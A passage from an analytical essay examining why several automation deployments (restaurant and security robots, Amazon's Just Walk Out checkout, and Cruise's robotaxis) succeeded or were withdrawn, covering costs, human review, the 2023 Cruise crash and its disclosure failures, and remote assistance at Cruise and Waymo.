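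BurgerFi had a similar experience with a robot waiter named Patty. Many customers enjoyed it and the servers liked the help, but tables did not turn over much faster. The company's technology chief called the robot a massive investment for "an extra pair of hands", and the chain had more than 120 restaurants to equip.

The small Las Vegas chain Rachel's Kitchen kept its robot, Servi, which was made by the same company as Rita. Staff use Servi mainly to help carry food to large tables. They have learned to work around its limits. It cannot open doors, and it stays off the patio because sunlight interferes with its navigation. The owner brought it in when staff were hard to find, which made its help more valuable.

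Complaints about earlier robot waiters were more often about outright breakdowns. IEEE Spectrum's *Shockingly, Robots Are Really Bad at Waiting Tables* describes machines in Guangzhou, China, that could not carry soup steadily and often stopped working. It contrasts them with Relay, Savioke's hotel delivery robot, which only has to take an item from one point to another. Relay is no faster than a person, but a guest waiting upstairs for a toothbrush does not hold up other guests.

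It is hard to tell whether customers rejected Rita. Nearly 60% of the diners Chili's surveyed said the robot did not improve their experience, but many of them may have been indifferent. Simbe advertises that 99% of shoppers are as likely or more likely to return after seeing robots in a store. Indifferent people would count toward both figures, so neither shows how many people disliked the robots.

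### Knightscope's security robots

Knightscope, a Silicon Valley company, rents out camera-equipped robots that patrol car parks, stations and shopping centres. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, a joint investigation with Proof News, found at least 21 deployments of security robots from all makers since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Knightscope had the most contracts and most of the cancellations. Several of the cancelled deployments were only pilots, so they are weaker evidence.

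San Antonio's airport decided not to lease a security robot after a one-month test in which it had trouble scanning badges and finding its way around, and did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. Price does not seem to have been the problem. The lease would have cost $21,000 a year, or about $2.40 an hour if the robot ran around the clock, while the average guard earns about $40,000 for a working year. Guards are paid to deal with problems as well as watch for them, and the robot could replace only part of that work.

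A guard robot's effectiveness is also hard to show, because the best result is that nothing happens. Dublin, Ohio, ended a two-year pilot in May 2026 after less than ten months. The robot had identified no criminal incidents, which could mean that it deterred crime, that it missed crime or that the park was quiet anyway. In Salem, Oregon, complaints about a car park were "drastically down" after robots from another company had left, but the police could not say whether the robots or new traffic-calming measures were responsible. An owner who cannot measure the return can easily cut the contract when money is short. Knightscope has since bought a company that supplies human guards and plans to offer guards and robots together.

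The San Francisco SPCA, an animal shelter, was unusual in thinking that its Knightscope robot was working. It reported less vandalism and theft after the robot arrived, and it paid about $6 an hour for the robot when the city's minimum wage was $14. *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry* (Morris, 2017) reported that the shelter gave the robot up in December 2017. A widely shared story had described the robot as a way to keep homeless people from camping nearby, which Knightscope denied. The shelter said it then received hundreds of messages inciting violence and vandalism against its building. City authorities had already advised the shelter not to use the robot on pavements without approval, so regulation may also have contributed to the decision.

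The people who objected were bystanders, who were neither adopting pets nor paying for the robot. Some were presumably neighbours, and many had probably only read about it. Their objections would not have shown up in a customer survey like the one Chili's ran, or in the shelter's accounts, where the robot looked like good value. Customers who dislike a machine use it less, which gradually raises the upkeep cost per task. Bystanders have no purchases to withhold, so they complain in public or go to the authorities, and the owner can face the consequences all at once.

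Public bodies face the same pressure. The New York Police Department returned a robotic dog to Boston Dynamics in 2021 after an outcry over surveillance. Toronto banned delivery robots that December. The ban was one of several kinds of local restriction that followed complaints about machines getting in people's way, including fears that they would block pavements for wheelchair users. A ban applies to every operator in the city, including any whose robots were profitable and popular with customers.

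## Amazon's cashierless checkout in grocery stores

Just Walk Out is Amazon's system for shopping without a checkout. Shoppers take items from the shelves and leave, and Amazon charges them for what its cameras and sensors recorded them taking. Amazon launched the system in 2018 in a Seattle convenience store called Amazon Go, and from 2020 installed it in many of its Amazon Fresh supermarkets. In April 2024, Amazon said it would remove Just Walk Out from 28 Fresh supermarkets and two Whole Foods stores in the United States, as Del Rey (2024) reported in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*.

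Walmart had dropped its shelf-scanning robots because employees in the aisles could do much of the same work. Amazon's withdrawal of cashierless checkout from its grocery stores started an argument about how much of the system's work people had been doing all along.

### How the system produces a bill

To prepare a shop, installers map it in three dimensions with an iPhone or iPad. They divide the map into product areas and match each area to the goods that belong there, according to VentureBeat, whose reporter visited Amazon's test shop in 2024. They also hang colour cameras from rails on the ceiling and fit weight sensors to the shelves. The system relies mainly on the cameras and uses the sensors only to help with small items, according to Amazon's *Enhancing Just Walk Out technology with multi-modal AI* (2024).

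The shopper presents a card or another form of payment at the gate. The software links it to a numeric code that lasts for one visit, as Amazon (2024) explained after the withdrawal. The cameras then track the shopper's head and hands. When a hand enters a product area, the software must determine which product the shopper touched, how many they took and whether they put any back. It updates a virtual cart after each movement, and Amazon charges the shopper after they leave.

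Until 2024, Amazon used a separate model for each of these questions and ran the models in sequence, so mistakes accumulated. If each of four models is right 99% of the time and the bill depends on all four, the bill is right only about 96% of the time. The system also had trouble with ordinary shop conditions, such as bad lighting or another shopper blocking the camera's view. It could then take a long time to work out what a shopper had taken, and Amazon acknowledges that it sometimes needed manual retraining.

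In July 2024 Amazon replaced the chain with a single model that processes all the camera and sensor data at once. The model is a transformer, the design behind large language models, but it produces a receipt instead of text. Amazon says it is more accurate but gives no error rate. Amazon's *The Evolution of Just Walk Out technology* describes a later version that needs no weight sensors. This version handles a routine purchase in one quick pass, but in a hard case it searches back through the video, zooms in and counts again.

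### Where people come in

Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice president who helped invent the system, told Del Rey that people do three jobs. Some watch recordings and label who took what, so that the algorithms can learn. Others audit a small sample of visits, because software cannot measure its own accuracy. And when the software's confidence in a conclusion falls below a threshold, a person may check the recording before Amazon sends the receipt.

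Labelling data to train the model affects costs very differently from checking doubtful purchases during operation. Once a model has learned to tell two similar soft drink cans apart, it can do so in every shop that sells them, so the labelling cost per sale falls as sales grow. Checking a doubtful purchase helps to produce only one bill, and the next doubtful purchase needs another check. In the saving-per-task formula, labelling is part of the fixed upkeep, while checking is part of the review cost that the owner pays on every sale. Auditing is also ongoing, but the sample need not grow in proportion to sales.

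The same work can serve both purposes. A person who corrects a doubtful receipt also produces a labelled example, and Kumar said that staff annotate the visits that fall close to the confidence threshold. Labelling can also become a permanent expense if the shop keeps changing its shelves. An accountant could honestly classify many of these hours either way, which is one reason the dispute over Just Walk Out has been hard to settle.

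### The dispute over 700 reviews

In May 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that Just Walk Out had required about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022. Amazon's internal target was 20 to 50, according to the passage Retail Insight Network quotes. The article also reported that more than 1,000 people in India labelled images and video and double-checked some transactions as part of their jobs.

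The story attracted little notice at the time. When Amazon announced the withdrawal 11 months later, a distorted version spread widely, in which workers in India watched shoppers live and rang up their purchases. Theo Wayt, who wrote the original article, complained about the distortion in The Information. Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn't Killing Just Walk Out* suggests that recent stories about remote assistance for driverless cars had helped the distorted version spread.

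Amazon's executives gave different replies. Jon Jenkins, who ran Just Walk Out, told Forrester that claims of heavy human involvement had "no factual basis". Yet Amazon had already acknowledged to The Information that its staff in India labelled footage and validated some transactions, and had disputed only the number of staff. Kumar conceded that when Amazon was creating its large stores, staff tagged "a significant portion" of the early transactions to train the algorithms. Kumar thought 700 in 1,000 sounded high but did not offer another number, and said that staff did not do this tagging while the system was generating the receipt.

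Kumar's explanation is plausible. Amazon opened 44 Fresh stores in the United States between September 2020 and September 2022, according to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder Andrew Ng sits on Amazon's board. Most of the stores had Just Walk Out, so Amazon would have needed a lot of labelled video from large shops around then.

The reported target fits this explanation less well. A team that labels video for training would normally plan around the number of examples it needs, whereas a target per 1,000 sales looks like a limit on running costs. Amazon could have used the same ratio to track how much labelling remained, but the target suggests that someone at Amazon expected some sales to need human attention indefinitely and wanted that share to be about 2% to 5%.

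Amazon's denial that anyone watched live video also leaves open the main question of how often a person decided what a shopper owed. *Amazon is removing its cashierless Just Walk Out system* (Day, 2024) reports that receipts arrived anywhere from a few minutes to hours after a visit, which left time for someone to settle a doubtful bill from a recording. Slow software could also explain the wait, since C-Store Dive attributes long processing times to the old method of handling the data piece by piece.

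The Information reported 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, but people may have reviewed fewer than 70% of sales, because one large basket could require several reviews. The workload would be substantial either way. If a review takes three minutes, a store with 1,000 sales a day would need 35 hours of reviewing at the reported rate, compared with 1 to 2.5 hours at the target rate.

People checked some real purchases, and if The Information's figures are right, human involvement in 2022 was far above Amazon's target. Neither Amazon nor The Information has shown how many of the reviews were for training and how many determined a customer's bill.

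Amazon has not disclosed what share of transactions people now review. Kumar told Del Rey that it is "a small portion" and declined to give the percentage. The company has also said that the share fell after 2022, but not by how much. In January 2026 it told American Banker, for *Amazon changes course on its checkout-free tech*, that people still help ensure that receipts are accurate in certain instances, when the AI system requests it. The slow mode in Amazon's newest model does much of what a human reviewer would do with a difficult recording, so it may have considerably reduced this work. But Amazon has not reported how many cases still reach a person, how long each one takes or how many wrong bills get through.

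### Why Amazon took it out of supermarkets

Explaining the withdrawal, Kumar said that people on a big grocery trip want to know how much they have spent, where to find things and whether their coupons have worked. Shoppers using Just Walk Out got no information until the receipt arrived, and it is easier to lose track of the total when the basket is large. Amazon's stated reasons for the withdrawal do not include human review. Some shoppers also disliked the entry gates or felt that Amazon had turned the supermarket into a vending machine, according to Day.

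Cost was another reason. Kumar said that Amazon's alternative, a shopping trolley with a screen and scanners called the Dash Cart, would always be cheaper. The number of carts a store needs depends on how many people shop there at once, whereas Just Walk Out needs cameras and sensors across the whole floor, so its cost rises with floor area even if the number of shoppers stays the same.

Amazon's hardware engineers had expected bulk orders to lower the cost of the equipment, but the orders were too small even after the number of stores passed 100, according to BloombergQuint's *Amazon Expands Sales of Its Cashierless Tech, While Scaling Back Itself*. The system also needed high ceilings, and fitting it into an existing shop could mean extensive remodelling. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* adds that development took 2,000 technologists and hundreds of millions of dollars in cloud computing.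 Amazon had hedged from the start by equipping some of its new supermarkets in 2020 with carts instead of ceiling cameras.

The remaining reason was that Amazon was redesigning its Fresh stores. A spokesman told Del Rey that the new layouts and product ranges would require significant retraining of Just Walk Out but much less of the carts. Retraining generally requires people to label new examples, so this reason is partly about human work, although Amazon did not describe it that way. Supermarkets rearrange their shelves for every season and promotion, so work that seems to be needed only once, when a store opens, can become regular maintenance.

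Some commentators blame the withdrawal on human review. Retail Insight Network writes that Amazon dropped the technology because labelling took too much labour and the model did not improve enough. This may be partly right, since labour was one of the system's costs. But the three reasons Amazon gave would have counted against using Just Walk Out in a supermarket even if nobody in India had reviewed sales.

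A change of strategy also played a part. Tony Hoggett, a grocery veteran who had joined in 2022 to run Amazon's grocery stores, told The Information that the company would revamp most of its existing Fresh supermarkets in 2024. The redesign followed complaints that the old layout was "soulless", according to EMARKETER's *Amazon ditches Just Walk Out as part of broader grocery revamp*. The remodelling gave Amazon a convenient time to remove the cameras. It probably affected when Amazon removed them more than whether it did, because a new manager would have had little reason to remove a system that suited supermarkets.

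The replacement was less automated than the original system. Early Dash Carts used cameras to identify whatever a shopper put in them, but Amazon later removed some of the cameras and asked shoppers to hold each item up to a pair of scanners. Like self-checkout, the cart gives shoppers some of the cashier's work, but it also shows them a running total and lets them correct a mistake while they are still holding the item. The shopper can confirm in a second what a reviewer would otherwise have to work out from a recording.

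Amazon reported that 98% of Dash Cart users were satisfied and that users spent 10% more than other Fresh shoppers. People who chose a cart may have liked gadgets or already been planning a large shop, so the comparison doesn't show that carts made them spend more. Jenkins told Forrester that carts accounted for 16% of sales in Fresh stores.

### What happened to the technology

The withdrawal was partial. Amazon kept Just Walk Out in its Go convenience stores and its small British Fresh stores, and continued to license it to other companies. It had moved the Just Walk Out team from its retail division to Amazon Web Services, its cloud computing business, in 2022, partly to reassure rival retailers that they would be dealing with a supplier rather than a competitor.

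Amazon then moved to close its own shops. In September 2025 it said it would close all 19 Fresh stores in Britain, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Milestone for Amazon Just Walk Out tech*. In January 2026 it announced that it would close its remaining 14 Go stores and 58 Fresh supermarkets in the United States and turn some of them into Whole Foods stores. Amazon said it had not found "the right economic model" for expanding them.

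Amazon had begun removing Just Walk Out from the American supermarkets almost two years before those closures, and the stores still did not do well enough to keep, so the closures are not a second failure of the checkout system. Wahba (2026), in *Amazon is closing its futuristic Go and Fresh stores*, blames dull merchandise and quotes the retail analyst Neil Saunders, who thought that neither chain was good at choosing and presenting products.

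Meanwhile the technology spread to other companies' premises, from more than 140 locations in April 2024 to more than 360, across five countries, by January 2026. Amazon also had it in the breakrooms of more than 40 of its own North American warehouses. New shops were still opening later in 2026. 365 Retail Markets (2026), an Amazon partner that installs the system, announced one in September at a technical college in Kirkland, Washington.

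Growth may nevertheless have been slower than Amazon expected. In April 2024 it said it would more than double its third-party stores that year. It reported adding 150 in 2025, which implies it had about 210 at the end of 2024, well short of twice the 140 it had when it made the forecast. The comparison is rough, because Amazon may have been counting from a lower number in January and some stores may have closed.

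Amazon has found it harder to sell the system to large retailers. It had offered the system to Woolworths, Australia's biggest retailer, and the department store chain Kohl's had considered it, according to The Information. By May 2023, no large store other than Amazon's own had installed it. Since then, its use has grown mainly in stadiums, hospitals, colleges, offices and warehouses.

### Why small shops with queues suit it

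A stadium shop makes many of its sales in a few short breaks, when everybody arrives at once. Fans who see a long queue go back to their seats without buying anything. Faster checkout therefore increases revenue as well as saving wages, whereas the slow robot waiter at Chili's held up the tables. A supermarket gains less, because someone who has spent 45 minutes filling a trolley rarely abandons it over a five-minute queue.

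Amazon's examples are consistent with this. Lumen Field, a Seattle stadium, reported 85% more transactions and 112% more sales per game after it opened its first Just Walk Out shop. The cafeteria wait at a Florida hospital fell from 25 minutes to three. Amazon chose these cases as advertisements, so they show what the system can do in a good location, not what a typical buyer should expect. Repeat orders are better evidence because the customer has already seen its own financial results. Lumen Field went from two shops to nine by April 2024 and had 15 by December 2025, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon’s Just Walk Out Tech Poised to Break into a Run* (2025).

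The Lumen Field figures also imply that the average purchase grew by about 15%. A wider selection could explain the increase, or fans may spend more when they don't see a total. If so, the missing total that bothered grocery shoppers could benefit a stadium.

Small shops are cheaper to cover with cameras, and many earn more from each square foot. Jenkins told Forrester that Amazon looks at a shop's net profit per square foot. Shops in airports and stadiums charge high prices for water and snacks in very little space, while supermarkets earn thin margins on a large floor. Jenkins also said that small shops with nearly identical shelf plans needed little or no human work. If an operator runs ten almost identical kiosks, the labelling for one helps with the other nine.

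Receipts for larger purchases are more likely to need a human check. Suppose the software flags 3% of items as uncertain, each independently of the others, and a person checks any receipt with at least one flagged item. A purchase of three items then needs a check about 9% of the time, and a weekly shop of 40 items about 70% of the time. To reduce the rate for the weekly shop to 5%, the upper end of Amazon's reported target, the software could flag only one item in 800.

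Reviewers who look only at the doubtful moments would do the same amount of work per item in the supermarket and the kiosk. But most supermarket customers would have to wait for their receipts, and they are the customers who most want to see the total. For the same reason, any per-sale figure, including The Information's 700, looks worse for a supermarket than for a kiosk with equally good software.

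Some shops also benefit from staying open without staff. Hospital workers can buy food at three in the morning. A hotel in Boston doubled its lobby shop's sales during unattended hours, according to Amazon's Anthony Leggett, who sells the system. A cashier serving a handful of customers overnight would cost far more per sale than at noon, so it is easier for the automated system to be the cheaper option.

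Amazon's newer models may weaken some of the objections to using the system in supermarkets. The company says the 2024 model can cope with rearranged shelves, and dropping the weight sensors should reduce the cost of covering a large floor. Neither change gives shoppers a running total. Small size alone also doesn't guarantee success, since the Go stores were small and had Just Walk Out from the beginning, and Amazon still closed them. Customers' alternatives may also matter, because an office worker who doesn't like the sandwiches at a Go store can walk to another shop, while a fan at half-time has few other places to buy a drink.

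## Cruise's robotaxis

Cruise, a San Francisco company majority-owned by General Motors (GM) since 2016, ran driverless taxis. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged an injured woman along a street. California suspended the company's permits that month, and within days Cruise had stopped its driverless cars across the country. GM stopped funding the robotaxis 14 months later. Amazon could remove cashierless checkout from supermarkets and keep it in stadiums, but Cruise had only one product, and every car ran the same software.

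The company had been growing fast, with 70 robotaxis in San Francisco at the end of 2022 and about 400 in all by the time it stopped. Mathews (2024) reports in *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* that employees disagreed about whether the cars were ready. One described cars freezing in the middle of a four-way stop, while another said that Cruise had tested them thoroughly before the launch. City officials complained that stalled cars blocked traffic. Some residents put traffic cones on the cars or slashed their tyres. These protests were rougher than the bystander objections that led the animal shelter to stop using its security robot.

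### The collision

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash's aftermath for Cruise and GM, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash itself. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing 5th Street at Market Street against the signal. The police judged the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault. The impact threw the woman into the next lane, where she landed about 0.78 seconds before a Cruise car named Panini reached her. Panini's software started to brake and steer a quarter of a second before contact, which slowed the car only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

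A human driver would have behaved differently after the collision. The response of Cruise's software depended partly on where on the car the impact occurred. If the front of the car hit a person, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there. After a side impact, which the software ranked as less severe, the car was supposed to pull over out of traffic.

The software worked out where the impact had occurred from the position it had recorded for the object just before contact. But the woman was lying on the road, mostly hidden from the car's lidar (laser sensors that measure distance), which detected only a raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and directed the car to pull over.

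Panini's left front wheel ran over the woman. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching her and began moving again about a twentieth of a second later. It was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed under the rules for pulling over, but its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane. It drove about 20 feet with the woman underneath and reached 7.7 miles per hour.

The car stopped because one of its rear wheels was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a mechanical fault. A side camera had her legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified or tracked them. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

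Brittleness explains only part of this. The stalled cars were brittle in the ordinary sense, because city streets are full of the things that confused them. But another vehicle rarely throws a pedestrian under the car. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that this fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. In the saving-per-task formula, such a collision adds very little to the error rate e, but its loss L is enormous.

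The estimate is less reassuring for a large fleet. Cruise had driven about five million miles in total, so it might have gone years without seeing the fault. A fleet that drives four million miles a week, about what Waymo's did in early 2026, would encounter it once every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

### What regulators learned

By the time Cruise briefed officials on 3 October, more than 100 of its employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. This second movement appears in notes from a preparatory meeting as the "Biggest issue candidly". Cruise still planned only to play a 45-second video and answer any questions, assuming the video would make clear what had happened.

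Cruise first briefed federal officials at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. The presenter's internet connection kept failing, and he paused the video at the moment of impact, took questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company sent NHTSA the whole video that afternoon, but the written report it filed the same day left the dragging out, although the rules call for details from before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging had drafted the report. A second report a week later also omitted it. Cruise corrected the record on 3 November, after GM pressed it to.

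Accounts conflict over what Cruise showed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) at the meeting. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage ended when the car first stopped and that the department learned of the second movement from another agency. All but one of the Cruise employees who attended said Cruise had played the full video. An examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the whole video, and that the bad connection may have kept viewers from seeing the end. The DMV received its own copy on 13 October.

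Cruise met with San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department later on 3 October, and this time the video played without trouble. When an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, Cruise said yes. This makes it less likely that Cruise planned to hide the dragging from the other agencies, since it could expect officials to talk to one another. It also shows how poor the approach was, because whether a regulator found out about the worst part of the accident depended on one employee's home internet.

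Cruise showed journalists only a clip that stopped just before its own car hit the woman, and it kept showing that clip after it had the full video. Its managers were preoccupied with correcting early reports that had left out the Nissan.

Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but no proof that employees had set out to mislead the regulators. The firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Some employees told the firm that colleagues had been relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging.

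The later criminal case makes it harder to accept that bad internet explains the whole episode. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. The company agreed to pay $500,000 and to three years of supervision in exchange for a deferred prosecution. The admission is compatible with Quinn Emanuel's finding, because the charge concerned the written report and Cruise had described the finding as applying to the oral briefings.

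### From suspension to closure

After the accident, some of Cruise's safety and engineering staff asked whether the company should ground the fleet. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer replied that the data did not justify doing so. The cars kept carrying passengers for another three weeks.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing. The two main reasons it gave were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Two days later the company voluntarily stopped its driverless cars in every city, and then halted supervised and manual driving as well.

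The recall followed on 2 November and covered 950 units of the driving software, all of which had the defect, according to Cruise. An earlier recall, described in Cruise's April *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), followed a collision with a city bus and covered 300 units, which were also all defective. A third recall, described in Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), covered 1,194 units.

After an accident, a robotaxi company differs from an ordinary taxi firm mainly in the share of its cars that may have to stop running. If a human driver makes a serious mistake, the firm can suspend that driver and keep the other cars on the road. All of Cruise's driverless cars had the same collision software, so any of them would probably have done what Panini did, and a regulator could not exempt some of them as safe. The number of paid tasks, n, fell to zero at once, while much of the upkeep, m,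 continued.

A fleet that runs identical software is also quicker to fix. Within a month of the crash, Cruise had written an update that would have kept Panini stationary and installed it in its test cars. Retraining several hundred human drivers in a month would be much harder. The engineering problem was therefore nearly solved when the long part of the shutdown began.

Vogt resigned in November, and in December Cruise laid off about a quarter of its staff. It restarted supervised driving on 14 May 2024, and Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* mentions that testing had resumed in Arizona. But Cruise never restored its paid driverless service. On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxis, citing an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand. It moved Cruise's engineers to its driver-assistance systems,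 which steer and brake on some roads but still require a person in the driver's seat. So part of the technology survived in cars whose drivers GM did not have to pay.

### Why GM gave up

The direct cost of the accident was small for GM. Mathews reports that the settlement with the woman was between $8 million and $12 million. California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million, according to KSFO. With the criminal fine, the total comes to about $10 million to $14 million. GM had lost $732 million on Cruise in the third quarter of 2023, or about $8 million a day, so the total was less than two days of losses at that rate.

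That quarter ended two days before the crash, so Cruise was already losing money heavily while its cars were running and its permits were intact. The accident therefore can't have caused the basic financial problem. GM lost about $1.9 billion on Cruise in the first nine months of 2023. One former worker told Mathews that Cruise was internally targeting revenue of $150 million a year by the end of 2023, about 6% of its annualized losses.

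GM was paying for growth. Insurance Journal reported that in June 2023 its chief executive, Mary Barra, was still forecasting that Cruise could bring in $50 billion by 2030. That is more than 300 times the internal target. An owner who believes such a forecast can tolerate years of losses more easily than a year with no passengers and no restart date.

The technical failure started the withdrawal but probably would not have ended the business by itself, since Cruise had a fix within a month. However, the DMV listed the car's behaviour as a separate reason for the suspension and might have acted on that alone, so full disclosure might not have saved the permits.

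The failure to disclose probably lengthened the halt more than the fault did. To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain why it had not shared complete data at first, as well as prove that the fault was gone. It also lost most of its senior managers, and the criminal case was not resolved until a month before GM's decision. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". The firm was asked to examine disclosure and left the safety of the cars to others, so it was likely to stress disclosure, but the sequence of events supports its view.

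Cost best explains why GM chose to close the service in December 2024 instead of waiting longer. Competition seems to have mattered less, and mostly because Cruise was halted while Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept carrying passengers in San Francisco. If Cruise had also been running, GM would still have faced a strong rival, but it would have had a growing business to weigh against the expense.

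### Remote assistance

In November 2023, the New York Times reported that Cruise's workers stepped in to help a car every 2.5 to five miles. Vogt responded on Hacker News, and Gizmodo thought his reply largely confirmed the story. Cruise then told CNBC that a remote-assistance session started about every four to five miles (*Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles*, 2023). The company mostly contested what the number meant, as Amazon did in its dispute over human review.

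Cruise's remote staff answered requests from the car's software rather than driving the car themselves. They might confirm that it was safe to proceed, identify an object or suggest a way round roadworks. Vogt said that the cars often requested help before it was clear they needed it, and that many sessions ended before anyone had looked. Sessions took up 2% to 4% of driving time. A year earlier Cruise had relied on people for less than 1% of driving time, according to GM Authority's *Remote human supervision may be required for autonomous vehicles* (2022). Cruise may have measured the two figures differently, but they give no sign that the need for help was shrinking as the fleet grew.

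"Every four to five miles" and "2% to 4%" describe the same work, although the first suggests constant supervision and the second very little. At an assumed average of 12 miles per hour, a car takes 20 to 25 minutes to cover four to five miles. If sessions take up 2% to 4% of that time, the average session lasts between 24 seconds and a minute.

The percentages also limit how many cars one person can help. If each car needs an assistant 4% of the time, an assistant who is never idle can serve 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 cars. At 2%, the limit is 50. Cruise had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, so assistants were in sessions between 30% and 80% of the time.

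Cruise needed that slack because the number of cars needing help at once varies. Suppose that 200 cars each need help 3% of the time, independently of one another, so that on average six need help at once. Six assistants, one for every 33 cars, would be too few about 39% of the time, while ten, one for every 20 cars, would be too few about 4% of the time. Cruise said it answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds, which would be impossible if every assistant were always busy.

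In practice the requests are not independent, because cars in the same city meet the same parade, storm or closed road. If a single event raises the share of cars needing help from 3% to 15%, then 30 of the 200 need it at once, and each assistant can cover fewer than seven cars in the fleet. Waymo had a surge of this kind in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights. Its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person. So many requests came in at the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars sat in the road while they waited. An operator must either pay for enough staff to handle such a peak or accept that its cars will stall during one.

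More assistants would not have helped the injured woman. Panini began moving again 1.83 seconds after it hit her, so even an answer within three seconds would have come too late. According to Mathews, the software had already chosen to pull over by the time a three-second video reached the assistants' screens. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who had advised NHTSA, told CNBC that it was important to know whether the car had called for help. The car had contacted the control room, but nobody there could have acted in time, whereas the operators Bainbridge described had seconds or minutes to take over.

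The remote assistants were also a small part of the workforce. The New York Times counted 1.5 operations workers for each of Cruise's 400 cars, according to a passage that forum user intercst quoted in *Interesting GM Cruise robotaxi statistic*. That makes about 600 people. With one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, Cruise would have needed 20 to 27 on duty at a time. Assistants worked 40 hours a week, so filling one position around the clock takes 4.2 of them. Cruise would have needed at most about 112 assistants, or fewer than one in five of its operations workers.

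Other staff did jobs that better driving software could not entirely eliminate. Cruise's operations centre in Arizona also housed customer service, crisis management and roadside dispatch, which is needed to retrieve cars that break down. People arguing over whether the cars were "really" driverless focused on the remote assistants and overlooked most of the labour costs.

DSHR's Blog (2023) used the figure of 1.5 workers per car to make a rough estimate that staff and equipment cost $306 a day for each robotaxi, which left it $162 a day worse off than a car with an Uber driver. A human-driven taxi on the road day and night would need about four drivers, so 1.5 workers per car could be a saving if the robotaxi is busy for most of those hours. A robotaxi that works a single shift would need more labour than the driver it replaced.

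### Waymo's comparison and the missing number

Waymo has kept its robotaxi service running through repeated software recalls. It recalled the software in 444 cars in February 2024 after collisions with a towed pickup truck, 672 that June after a collision with a telephone pole, 1,212 in May 2025 after collisions with gates and chains, and 3,067 in December 2025 after cars drove past stopped school buses. As at Cruise, each fault affected the whole fleet, and Waymo updated the software each time. The number of cars recalled rose mainly because the fleet grew.

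Waymo has better evidence of its safety than Cruise ever had, although Waymo did much of the analysis itself. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, driven up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries. But this does not prove that Waymo's cars would have handled Panini's situation correctly, because an event that occurs once in 100 million miles could easily be missing from 56.7 million.

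Remote staffing does not obviously explain why Waymo survived and Cruise did not. In early 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one for every 43 cars, more than twice as many cars per assistant as at Cruise, but many of Waymo's cars would have been parked or charging. The fleet drove about four million miles a week, which at average speeds of 15 to 25 miles per hour implies that only 950 to 1,600 cars were moving at a given moment. Each assistant therefore covered 14 to 23 moving cars, which is close to Cruise's 15 to 20.

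The comparison would be much more useful if Waymo said how often its cars ask for help. Cruise published its own figures only after a newspaper had printed worse ones. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their cars ask for help, among other questions. All seven declined to answer this one, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

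Waymo's staffing limits the share of its cars that can be getting help at any moment. If all 70 assistants were busy every minute, each with one car, they would be helping about 4% to 7% of the cars on the move. The true share must be lower, because Waymo needs to keep some assistants free, but it could be 3% or 0.3%. The difference matters to anyone trying to work out whether robotaxis are profitable, and to a regulator who wants to know what would happen if the connection failed.

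The companies did answer some of Markey's other questions. Half of Waymo's assistants work overseas, and Waymo requires them to have a local driving licence but not an American one. None of the other six companies uses overseas assistants. Tesla's staff can go beyond giving advice and drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

Markey's office is particularly worried about delays in the connection. A signal takes 250 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and an overseas assistant, compared with 150 for an assistant in the United States. The office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Such delays are a serious concern for anyone steering a car remotely, but less so for someone answering a question, because a person takes far longer than a tenth of a second to understand what a camera shows.

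A wrong answer from a remote assistant is the larger danger. Every company assured Markey's office that its software would ignore unsafe advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The assistant, whose role included catching the software's mistakes, introduced one that the software did not catch. To reveal such errors, companies would have to report how often the help was wrong, as well as how often people helped.

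## Voice ordering at drive-through restaurants

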